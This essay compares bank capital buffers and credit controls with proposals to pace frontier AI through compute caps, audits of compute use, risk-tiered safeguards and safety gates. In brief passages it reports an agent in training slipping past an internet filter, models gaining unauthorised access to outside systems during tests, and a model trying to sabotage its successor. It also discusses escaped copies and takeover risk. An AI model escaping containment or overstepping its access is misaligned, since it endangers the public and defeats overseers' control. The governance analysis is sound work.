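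The two sets of results are compatible, because banks avoided using buffers that were still in force but lent more when an authority lowered the requirement. The size of the effect is much harder to know. Governments were guaranteeing loans, central banks had cut interest rates, and many regulators had restricted dividends, so few banks suffered the losses that the buffer was meant to absorb. Miettinen and Nier point out that larger losses could have made the release less effective, because frightened banks would have hoarded the capital, or more effective, because more banks would have been at their capital limits.

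### When a countercyclical rule does harm

Economists have also tested such rules in simulated economies, with mixed results. Basten and Koch cite a simulation in which the buffer slows credit growth in a boom. Other researchers conclude that countercyclical requirements damage the economy.

Hecker, Jang and colleagues, in *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules*, tried to find out how much depends on the choice of model. They took 12 models in which bank capital plays a central role and gave them all the same rule:

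requirement = normal requirement × (credit-to-output ratio / its normal value)^φ

The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the regulator responds. Suppose the normal requirement is 8% and the credit ratio is 10% above its normal value. The requirement stays at 8% if φ is 0, rises to 8.8% if φ is 1, and rises to about 10.6% if φ is 3. For each model, the researchers looked for the φ that best kept the credit ratio steady, while also giving weight to avoiding large changes in the requirement and, in most versions, to steady output.

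The best response to a rising credit-to-GDP ratio ranged from none to very strong, depending on the model. It depends partly on what is disturbing the economy, which regulators can't reliably identify at the time. A higher capital requirement helps if banks have become reckless, but not if the ratio has risen because output has collapsed.

Hecker and colleagues then looked for one rule that performed tolerably in all 12 models, and found one with a fairly muted response. The more models they included, the more cautious the rule became. They also cite Rubio and Unsal (2020), who found that when regulators have incomplete information, responding strongly to every deviation in credit can make things worse. These findings are a good argument against an aggressive formula, but they do not show that a muted rule would stop a boom, and Spain's experience suggests that it would not.

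### Britain's corset

Some governments have limited growth in lending directly instead of slightly raising its cost. These limits, which are closer to what advocates of pacing want for AI, have had mixed results.

Britain dropped its ceilings on bank lending in 1971, and lending surged. In December 1973 the Bank of England introduced the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset. It limited the growth of each bank's interest-bearing deposits, on the theory that a bank unable to attract new money would have to lend less. At first, each bank could expand these deposits by 8% over about six months from its average for the last three months of 1973, and by 1.5% a month after that.

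A bank that grew faster than its limit allowed had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. The share was 5% for a small overshoot, then 25%, and 50% once the bank was more than 3% over its limit. At the 50% rate, a bank that paid 12% interest on an extra £100 of deposits would have had to hand over £50 and earn 24% on the other £50 to break even.

The Bank of England switched the corset on three times: from December 1973 to February 1975, from November 1976 to August 1977, and from June 1978 to June 1980. Because each bank's allowance depended on its past size, a bank that expected the corset to return had a reason to expand early. In 1978 the Bank measured growth from average deposits over the six months to April. That period had ended before the announcement, so it was too late for banks to respond by inflating their starting point.

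The penalties restrained the deposits the Bank counted, but banks found another way to supply credit, known as the "bill leak". A company that wanted to borrow issued a bill, a short-term IOU. Its bank guaranteed the bill for a fee, and an investor bought it. The investor then held something almost as safe as a bank deposit, but neither a loan nor a deposit appeared on the bank's balance sheet.

In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, which let British companies deposit and borrow sterling abroad, where the corset did not apply. This made the corset pointless, and the government ended it in June 1980. The next month the main measure of the money supply jumped by about 5% as business returned to the banks' books. The corset had failed to stop monetary growth and had caused the official figures to understate it for some time.

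### The American credit controls of 1980

On 14 March 1980, with inflation above 14%, US President Jimmy Carter authorised the Federal Reserve to control credit under a 1969 law. The Fed asked banks to voluntarily limit their lending growth to between 6% and 9% for the year. It also required lenders to deposit 15% of any increase in certain consumer loans with the Fed, without interest. This requirement covered credit cards and unsecured personal loans but not mortgages or car loans.

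The rule's terms were milder than those of the corset, whose top rate was 50%. Lenders and households reacted far more strongly than the rule required. Card companies stopped taking new customers, many households concluded that borrowing had become unpatriotic or even illegal, and some people cut up their credit cards and posted them to the White House. Consumer credit shrank, and the economy contracted at an annual rate of about 8% in the second quarter.

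The controls were only one cause, since a recession had begun in January and the Fed had pushed interest rates to extraordinary levels. But consumer borrowing collapsed so suddenly that the Fed was alarmed. It began relaxing the controls in May and announced in early July that it would end them. Borrowing and output then recovered quickly, and inflation was still about 12% at the end of the year. The programme had lasted less than four months, which was too short to show whether it could have kept credit on a chosen path.

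### Vietnam's quotas

Vietnam has limited credit growth for much longer. Bank lending grew by more than 50% in 2007 and by more than 30% in both 2009 and 2010, and inflation passed 20% in 2011. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, responded with annual limits on credit growth. In 2012 it sorted banks into four groups by soundness. The strongest could expand their lending by up to 17%, the next group by up to 15% and the third by up to 8%, while the weakest could not expand at all. It later gave each bank its own quota, based on the bank's rating and the government's target for the whole economy.

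Credit growth fell to about 9% in 2012 and then stayed between roughly 12% and 18% a year for the rest of the decade. Weak demand and bad loans explain part of the initial drop, so the quotas weren't the only cause. Still, this is the only one of these cases in which growth stayed near an official target for years. The central bank had advantages that the Bank of England lacked, because the state owned several of the largest banks and borrowers had few other sources of credit.

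Vietnam's quotas also had drawbacks. In 2022 many banks used up their quotas well before the end of the year and had to turn away sound borrowers until the central bank raised the limits in December. Critics complained that banks spent their time petitioning officials for larger quotas. Property developers had meanwhile raised large sums by selling bonds to the public, a market that seized up in 2022 after arrests for fraud. Even at a steady 14% a year, bank credit grew fast enough to reach about 134% of GDP by the end of 2024, which is very high for a country at Vietnam's income level.

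In July 2025 the prime minister told the central bank to prepare a plan for removing the quotas, with a trial from 2026. The central bank was meant to rely on capital and liquidity standards instead, as most countries do. But the government was also aiming for much faster economic growth, which a limit on credit hindered.

### A limit on risky mortgages

The Bank of England's current limit on mortgages is much narrower than any of these. Since October 2014, the Bank has capped mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income at 15% of a lender's new home loans. Small lenders are exempt. A lender that makes 10,000 home loans a year can make up to 1,500 of these large ones. The cap applies only to their share, so the lender can make as many loans in total as it likes.

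When the rule began, only about a tenth of new mortgages were above the threshold. The Bank wanted to stop lending standards from slipping if house prices rose sharply, not to reduce lending immediately. Because the limit affected hardly anyone at first, lenders had little reason to oppose it.

The limit was tighter in practice than on paper because lenders stayed some way below 15% to avoid breaking it by accident. In early 2025 the share across the whole market was still only around 10%. In July 2025 the Bank changed the rule so that individual lenders could go above 15% as long as the market as a whole did not. This let lenders use the slack without raising the overall limit. But no single lender is now responsible for the total, so if it approaches 15%, regulators will have to decide who must cut back.

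### Advice for a designer of growth limits

The size of a charge should depend on what a firm gains by growing. Swiss regulators added about 0.04% to the cost of a mortgage in a rising market, and prices kept rising. A developer that expects a better model to bring in billions would likewise keep growing despite a comparable charge on compute. Slowing growth requires either a strict limit on a quantity or a charge high enough to have the same effect.

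Once a limit constrains firms, they will look for substitutes that it doesn't cover. The Bank of England cared about credit but counted deposits, and bank guarantees allowed credit to grow without deposits growing. It would have done better to count all the credit that banks provided or guaranteed, including loans that weren't on their books. It also needed figures on borrowing outside the banks, which would have exposed the bill leak much earlier.

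Setting each firm's allowance as a percentage of its past size gives the largest firms the most room and gives every firm a reason to expand before the limit takes effect. A regulator can address the early expansion by measuring size over a period that has already ended. Vietnam's approach of giving sounder firms more room is an attractive way to avoid favouring the largest, but it requires ratings that officials can defend, since every firm will dispute its own.

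A shared limit for the whole industry leaves less of the allowance unused than separate limits for each firm, as the mortgage rule shows. But it needs a procedure for dividing up cuts, agreed before any are required. With thousands of mortgages a month, a regulator can see the total rising gradually and act in time. In an industry with four or five large firms, one firm's decision could take the total from well under the limit to well over it.

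The hardest question is how strict to make a limit, because the evidence is mixed. Spain's mild requirement made no difference to the boom, while in America a modest charge and a presidential announcement helped to stop consumer lending almost immediately. It is probably sensible to start with a loose limit, as the Bank of England did in 2014, and tighten it in small steps, so the regulator can learn how firms respond before the stakes are high. But the Bank has never had to tighten its mortgage limit in a boom, and when it eventually changed the rule, it loosened it.

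## How much of the bank buffer carries over to AI?

Officials could adjust a limit on AI much as they adjust the bank buffer, by publishing an indicator and explaining each decision. It is less clear what AI developers would hold in place of capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes in detail an AI version of Basel III, the package of bank rules that includes the buffer.

Pranav Mehta, of MATS Research in Berkeley, argues that AI policy has the same gap bank regulation had before 2008. Companies and governments assess models one at a time, and nobody watches for risks building up across the industry. For example, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar systems at other companies before any company has finished its own review.

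The design covers the models that companies use internally for research, testing and production. Companies often have these models before the public does, they include the most capable versions, and few laws apply to them.

The first layer of the design is a reporting system. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators tell a government clearing house about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and failures of safety training. The clearing house passes each report to specialists who have agreed in advance what to do, such as cutting a system off from the network. It also looks for patterns that no single company could see, such as the same jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) working on two companies' models in the same reporting period. Mehta suggests two US Commerce Department agencies to run the clearing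 house, but neither has the power to require reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

### How Mehta's safety buffers work

The second layer uses three measurements to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model, which usually counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous model for A and its most widely deployed model for R. ECAR is Mehta's counterpart to a bank's risk-weighted assets. A powerful model with no outside connections would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum R for very capable models.

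Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. It multiplies each hour by one weight for the tester's independence from the developer and another for the tester's access to the model. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, while access only through the ordinary customer interface has 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts, in unfamiliar conditions and on long tasks. A high ECAR, too few hours of testing or a low robustness score leads to stricter safeguards.

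Mehta works through an invented case, using thresholds that are only illustrative. Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and assists about 400 of a company's researchers. It can use many tools but can't deploy code by itself, so Mehta puts its autonomy at 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85. It also writes to a pipeline that supplies code to other systems, so Mehta puts its reach at 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimate is:

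3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so on this estimate Model X would avoid it. But the regulator uses the top of each range, to discourage companies from withholding information:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

That puts Model X in the strictest tier. The uncertainty about reach matters more here than the uncertainty about autonomy, although Mehta blames the company for disclosing only part of what the model's tools can do, which widened the range for autonomy. If full disclosure had fixed autonomy at 0.70, the result would still have been 5.25 × 10²⁵.

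The next step is to count the hours of testing:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours of testing, and Model X has had fewer. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it stops behaving safely on long tasks. The company must therefore restrict the model's network connections and stop it writing to the code pipeline until an independent audit. The company can't give the model more users or tools, and outsiders must evaluate it before the regulator reconsiders.

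None of this stops the company from training a bigger model. A bigger model would have a higher ECAR and so need stricter safeguards, which makes scaling more expensive. But the design mainly controls how companies deploy models and how fast. It could slow research indirectly, because a company that can't expand its use of Model X gets less help from it in building a successor. The testing requirement would hardly slow anyone at the level in the example, since one independent evaluator with full access could supply the missing 412 hours in about ten weeks.

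### The surge index

The countercyclical part of the design applies to the whole industry. As a guide, officials would use the Capability Surge Index, which measures how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers' frontier models has been rising. They would also consider how quickly AI agents are improving on standard tests and whether any model has crossed a preset danger threshold.

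Officials would use the index under guided discretion, as bank regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap. They would tighten safeguards in a surge and relax them in calmer periods. Mehta thinks rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive political changes than rules that only get stricter.

The index is flawed because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. Suppose one developer's model scores 1 for autonomy and another's scores 0.7, and the first then becomes twice as autonomous. Its score stays at 1, while the other's falls to 0.35. If compute and reach haven't changed, the combined ECAR falls even though the industry has become more dangerous. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage, and it is reasonable for comparing models at one moment, but measuring growth requires a fixed scale. The tests of AI agents might still reveal the increase in autonomy.

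Mehta gives no formula for turning the index into a setting, unlike the Basel Committee, which gave one for the credit gap. The paper also contains no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that any of the measurements predicts harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Mehta acknowledges that AI capability is harder to verify than bank capital. A bank's capital equals its assets minus its debts, auditors check both, and every loan on its books is also a debt on someone else's. There is no similar equation for capability, and a technique, unlike a pound of capital, can belong to two developers at once if one copies it from the other.

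Ordinary company accounts are only a partial substitute. Anthropic published its accounts in October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A regulator could use such figures to check how much compute a company has, but not what its models can do. Bank risk weights are also estimates, and banks have gamed them, but regulators apply them to audited loans. Compute is the only part of ECAR that anyone could check in a similar way. In the Model X example, moving from the lowest to the highest estimates of autonomy and reach changes the result almost fourfold.

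Banks also have lenders and trading partners who would lose money if the bank failed, and who demand better terms or leave when they get worried. Mehta wrote in July that AI has no market that continuously reprices a developer's risk. This has been a little less true since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and lost more than half of that gain by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

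But a share price reflects only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much a model harms other people, and most of those people have no contract with the developer to renegotiate. Shareholders also profit when a company moves fast, so the price could rise as the danger grows.

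Insurance premiums might be a better signal. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some insurers advertise cover for chatbots' false statements and for models whose accuracy declines. A fault in one widely used model is much harder to insure, because many customers could claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. If investors demanded a higher return, that would be a warning, but they know much less about the models than developers do, and issuing the bond first requires a costly assessment.

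*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys of experts. To encourage honesty, the surveys would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The fee would put a price on the danger, but that price would come from expert opinion and might change only once a year.

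Another difference is that central banks can rescue banks whose buffers are too small. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The US authorities guaranteed the deposits, and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to other banks. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) concludes that early intervention stopped the runs from becoming a systemic crisis. Nobody could mount a similar rescue if a misaligned AI system had spread to computers around the world. After smaller accidents, developers can repair a system or switch it off, so the lack of a rescuer matters most for disasters that can't be reversed. This is a reason to set an AI limit more cautiously than a bank buffer.

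Credit also moves in cycles. Borrowers eventually repay or default, which tends to bring an inflated credit ratio back down. AI capability keeps rising, with surges along the way, so Mehta applies the idea of a cycle to the speed of progress. This is sensible, but it can lead to relaxing limits too early. Suppose capability, on some agreed scale, normally doubles each year but quadruples in one exceptional year. A rule based on speed would relax limits once growth returned to its usual rate, even though models would still be twice as capable as they would have been without the surge. That would be a mistake if safety work had not caught up.

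Mehta's basic safeguards partly solve this, because they depend on each model's compute as well as the industry's speed. A throttle could also include an equivalent of banking's positive neutral rate, which would keep a moderate limit in place when progress is slow.

Finally, bank regulators have much more history to learn from. Laeven and Valencia list 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. There have been no AI catastrophes that regulators could use to calibrate limits on development.

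They could use reverse stress tests instead, in which testers start with a disaster and work backwards to what could cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends these for cyberattacks on the financial system, where the dangerous scenario "cannot be read off the past". For frontier AI, testers might imagine a swarm of agents hijacking much of the internet, then ask how capable the agents would have to be and which safeguards would have to fail. They might well find a missing safeguard, but they wouldn't learn how likely the disaster is, so the exercise couldn't settle whether a regulator should let compute grow by 20% or 50% a year.

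### Tightening when trouble strikes

Regulators release the bank buffer in a crisis, but an authority would tighten a limit on the pace of AI development after a serious incident, until it understood what had gone wrong. The models that caused the incident would still exist, and developers would still want to build better ones.

OpenAI has already paused training voluntarily. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed a repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported that this was the company's second pause. The first, announced in August, lasted two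 weeks. OpenAI's own rules required that pause because the company had judged that an unreleased model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded to the first pause by arguing that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Mowshowitz concludes from its October filing that the company will not pace its development alone. A public authority could tighten the limit for every developer that might have the same fault, so that the company that found it first would not fall behind its competitors by stopping.

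An AI authority would also have to reverse the bank buffer's timing rules, tightening limits immediately and loosening them only after checks.

The bank buffer rewards caution in a way that this arrangement doesn't. A bank can use the capital it built up in a boom when a crisis comes, whereas a developer that kept to a slow pace before an incident would have to go even slower afterwards, perhaps because of a rival's mistake. Developers would have more reason to cooperate if the limit also required them to build up something they could use in an emergency.

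### What could AI developers hold in reserve?

Mehta uses "buffer" for extra testing, audits and restrictions on models. These can make an accident less likely or less damaging, but nobody can draw on them afterwards as a bank draws on capital. A reserve has to exist before trouble starts and be quickly available when it does.

Money is the most obvious candidate for an AI buffer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that frontier developers could insure one another through a jointly owned non-profit company. Nuclear power operators have such an insurer, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes encouraging AI developers to copy them, arguing that private insurers will probably not supply enough cover much beyond $500 million. A shared fund could compensate the victims of a large cyberattack, but it couldn't stop an attack in progress. Trout points out that even governments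 couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

Safety staff could help stop an attack if they weren't already fully occupied. A developer could employ more of them than it needs in ordinary times, as a fire service does, and give them research they can drop at short notice. It would have to hire them in advance, because it couldn't recruit and train specialists during an emergency.

Compute is probably the most promising reserve, since a company can move it between jobs quickly. Much of the compute developers already use for safety doesn't qualify. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds 20% to its compute overhead during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but the monitors use that compute all the time, so it isn't held in reserve. Suppose a regulator required each developer to be able to switch 10% of its compute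 to defence at short notice (an invented figure). A company with a million chips would have 100,000 available to find and repair security flaws or search for escaped copies of a model. If those chips normally did capabilities research, moving them to defence would also slow that research, so the authority could release the reserve and tighten the limit in a single step.

The defenders would still need models they could trust. If the emergency began with a flaw in a developer's best model, running more copies of it could make the emergency worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends a variety of AI monitors, and argues that the market will not provide enough prevention because much of the benefit goes to others. A reserve would therefore probably have to be compulsory and include models from several developers.

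### Function without form

Mehta anticipates the objection that the design borrows the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and so gives false assurance. Mehta replies that Basel's functions can transfer to AI even if their form can't, and that the measurements are a starting point for pilots to test and correct.

This is a good defence of the reporting system and of guided discretion, because officials don't need an audited measure of capability to look for weaknesses that several companies share, or to publish an indicator and explain why they overruled it. But it does little to justify the word "buffer", since Mehta's design has no reserve to absorb losses. The design borrows the countercyclical buffer's procedure for adjusting a requirement and applies it to safeguards that would be worth considering even if Basel III didn't exist.

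Mehta's proposed pilots would also leave the most doubtful measurements untested. In these exercises, one team would simulate an emergency, such as an insider stealing a model, and another would respond. The organisers would record how quickly the responders assessed the problem and whether they adopted the right protections. This would test the reporting system well, but it wouldn't show whether a robustness score of 0.75 is high enough.

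Records of real incidents would be more useful for checking whether models with low scores cause more of them. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. If every developer had to report such cases along with the models' scores, researchers could make this comparison.

Until someone does this, small choices could determine whether a model passes. Model X fails the testing requirement partly because Mehta gives the company's own testers an independence weight of 0.3. With a weight of 0.65, the same work would count as 1,008 hours and the model would pass. There is no evidence yet for preferring either number.

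## What could a throttle limit?

A throttle must act on something officials can measure. Leicht divides the proposals into three types. Input limits restrict the resources used to develop AI, mainly compute. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. The table lists the main candidates, with example settings for each.

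| Type | Limited quantity | Possible setting | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Compute used in one training run | A ceiling that rises each year | How many chips ran, and for how long |
| Input limit | Share of a company's compute spent on capabilities research | At most 15% | The purpose of each job on the company's chips |
| Safety gate | Assessed risk of catastrophe | At most 1% a month | The company's evidence that its models are safe |
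| Speed limit | Age of the models that help with research | At least 60 days | Which models researchers and their AI agents use |

### A rising cap on training runs

The simplest input limit is a ceiling on the compute used to train one model, raised on a published schedule. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁷ operations and rises by 50% a year (invented figures). An inspector can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the ceiling after about 116 days. A run that needs a large data centre for four months is hard to hide. Lawyers are also used to the measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even under existing law.

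Better algorithms weaken the cap, because they let a developer train an equally good model with less compute. If they made training three times as efficient each year, a cap that rose by 50% a year would let effective compute grow 4.5-fold annually. To hold that growth to a doubling each year, the regulator would have to lower the cap by a third every year. It would also have to know how fast algorithms were improving, information that companies keep secret.

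Developers can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute for inference. A model that works on a problem for hours, or a hundred copies that check each other's work, can solve tasks that a single quick attempt can't. The answers can then become training data for the next model, so some of the compute used to build the successor counts as inference, which the cap doesn't cover. A cap on individual runs also doesn't limit the many smaller experiments researchers run to find better algorithms.

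A regulator could still use a training cap as a backstop against a sudden jump in scale. But most of the recent proposals try to limit all the compute a company spends on improving its models, whatever the size of the job.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project proposed in August to limit capabilities research by reserving most of a company's compute for other purposes. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. It would also have to use at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, or donate that share to non-profit safety researchers. That would leave at most 5% for building better models.

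Part of the appeal is that the company keeps earning money from its chips. Leicht points out that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's compute from research to inference, and that the Trump adviser David Sacks, who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, has said something similar.

A developer could get around the customer share by buying training data that an outside firm had generated with the developer's model, or by training on its own records of customers' conversations. The plan would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on anything they retain from customers' use of their models. Companies might also stockpile training data before the limit took effect, much as British banks had reason to expand before the corset returned.

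The safety share is harder to police, because most research mixes safety and capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate the two, so it would instead require companies to publish the research they do with the safety share. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

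Requiring companies to publish all their code would also lead them to keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments, making the results less relevant to the models that matter. The plan would allow exceptions for sensitive code and let auditors approve further redactions, as long as any advance in capabilities was still published. The safety share would start at 5%, small enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities research, and rise to 25% once the rules seemed to work. Even then, the group assumes in its modelling that published safety work would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

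A throttle may not need to take compute from capabilities research at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly at the start, lowers the risk to 51%. A 25% risk falls to 14%. Of the rules tested, the best one that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

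This challenges plans that protect customers and restrict research. But the regulator in Gan's model has a deadline for every capability milestone, so we can learn little from the model about the longer delays that many advocates of pacing want. Gan also assumes that safety research turns compute into knowledge that lowers the danger. The people most likely to want a cap, those who think alignment is very hard, would dispute that.

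### Auditing what the chips are for

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed capping capabilities research directly. The plan, also from the AI Futures Project, relies on each company regularly disclosing how it uses its compute and on an independent auditor checking those disclosures.

The company first logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log records the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also links the job to any AI agent that started it and to any agents or further jobs that it started. Without those links, an auditor could not trace work that agents started on their own. For customer work, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it feeds into training. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, so the auditor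 would have no transcripts to read for them.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. It uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models to help with any of these. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for instance in spare machines or newly delivered racks.

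Counting mixed work as capabilities closes the easiest loophole, but it penalises safety research that happens to make models more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and many edge cases. They argue that the exact line doesn't matter much, as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from the work it calls non-capabilities.

Finally the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The plan's invented example shows what a reader would see before and after a company slowed down:

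| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The customer work that feeds into training counts towards the cap, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%.

Each disclosure would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. This check takes little effort and is fairly powerful. If a tenth of the supposed non-capabilities compute were really used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the figure were only 2%, the chance would be about 45% in any one disclosure, but a company that kept cheating would face a new sample every fortnight.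 The check depends on readers recognising capabilities research from the company's own descriptions.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a real slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry particularly about research on outside compute that isn't logged, and about capabilities work labelled as safety research. Staff could drift into either without intending to deceive anyone. To make false disclosures riskier for companies, the plan would put the disclosures first into the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and later into financial reports or another channel where a false statement brings real liability.

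They think auditors could, with further measures, keep the error to about 6% even against a determined company. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% on capabilities research, two fifths more than the rule allows. That would be tolerable for a rough limit, but a problem for an authority that wanted to move the cap from 15% to 13%, because the change would be smaller than the error.

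### What a 15% cap might achieve

In the post announcing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration driven by automated research) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

The AI Futures Project makes forecasts of this sort with a simulation, the AI Futures Model, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The model's results depend heavily on its input values, for which the group has generally used its own members' median guesses.

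A much simpler formula gives a sense of where a year might come from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the compute available to test ideas:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 15% leaves that research with 23% as much compute as before. If labour stays the same, progress falls to about 51% of its previous rate, so a year's worth of progress takes nearly two years. This estimate is close to Larsen and Dean's, but it omits two large effects. AI agents run on the same chips, so the cap would also reduce labour and slow progress further. The company would also keep buying chips, which would weaken the slowdown.

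The second effect is that any cap set as a share of a company's compute loosens as that compute grows. If total compute doubles every year, 15% of it will match the original 66% in just over two years, without anyone deciding to loosen the limit. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed amount instead, such as 10% of what each company was spending on compute at the end of 2026. A fixed cap would not grow by itself, but like the corset it would favour the largest companies and reward any that expanded before it began.

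Tadepalli argues that compute is the right thing to limit. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match, since ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Allowing for that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If this is right, a regulator can slow automated research by limiting compute, without measuring how automated the research is.

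The AI Futures Project itself raised a different objection in August. A constant share adds most of its extra time early on, when models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models are good enough to help with safety research. An adjustable cap could address this by starting loose and tightening in response to measurements of capability, but somebody would have to tighten it just as the models were becoming most valuable.

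### Safety gates

A safety gate limits the danger directly. In its August plan, the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal rule was a limit on assessed risk. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The regulator would take a weighted average of these estimates and require it to stay below a maximum, for example 1% a month.

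That is a very high risk. If three companies each ran exactly that risk, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. It chose 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone without falling behind, not because it considers that level safe.

The advantage is that a company could meet the limit in whatever way reduced the danger most. It might withdraw a model that had tried to sabotage its successor, or choose an algorithm that needed ten times the compute but was easier to understand. A company under a compute cap would have no reason to do either. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move faster.

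But nobody knows how to make the assessment. Westover, writing for the same group in November, argues that there is currently no convincing way, even in theory, to show that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under pressure from companies, so dangerous models would probably receive official approval. A regulator could also favour one company over another, which would be hard to prove. The August plan had conceded much of this. Corruption would be easier to catch with a compute cap, because an official would have to overlook a breach of a numerical limit.

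Westover also thinks that a gate slows development too late, only when danger is close. While a company works towards the gate, spies can steal its algorithms, and a promise to stop later does little to persuade rivals to slow down now. A regulator could set the gate well before the point of danger, but it would then block models that nobody could show to be harmful, and the pressure to let them through would be even stronger.

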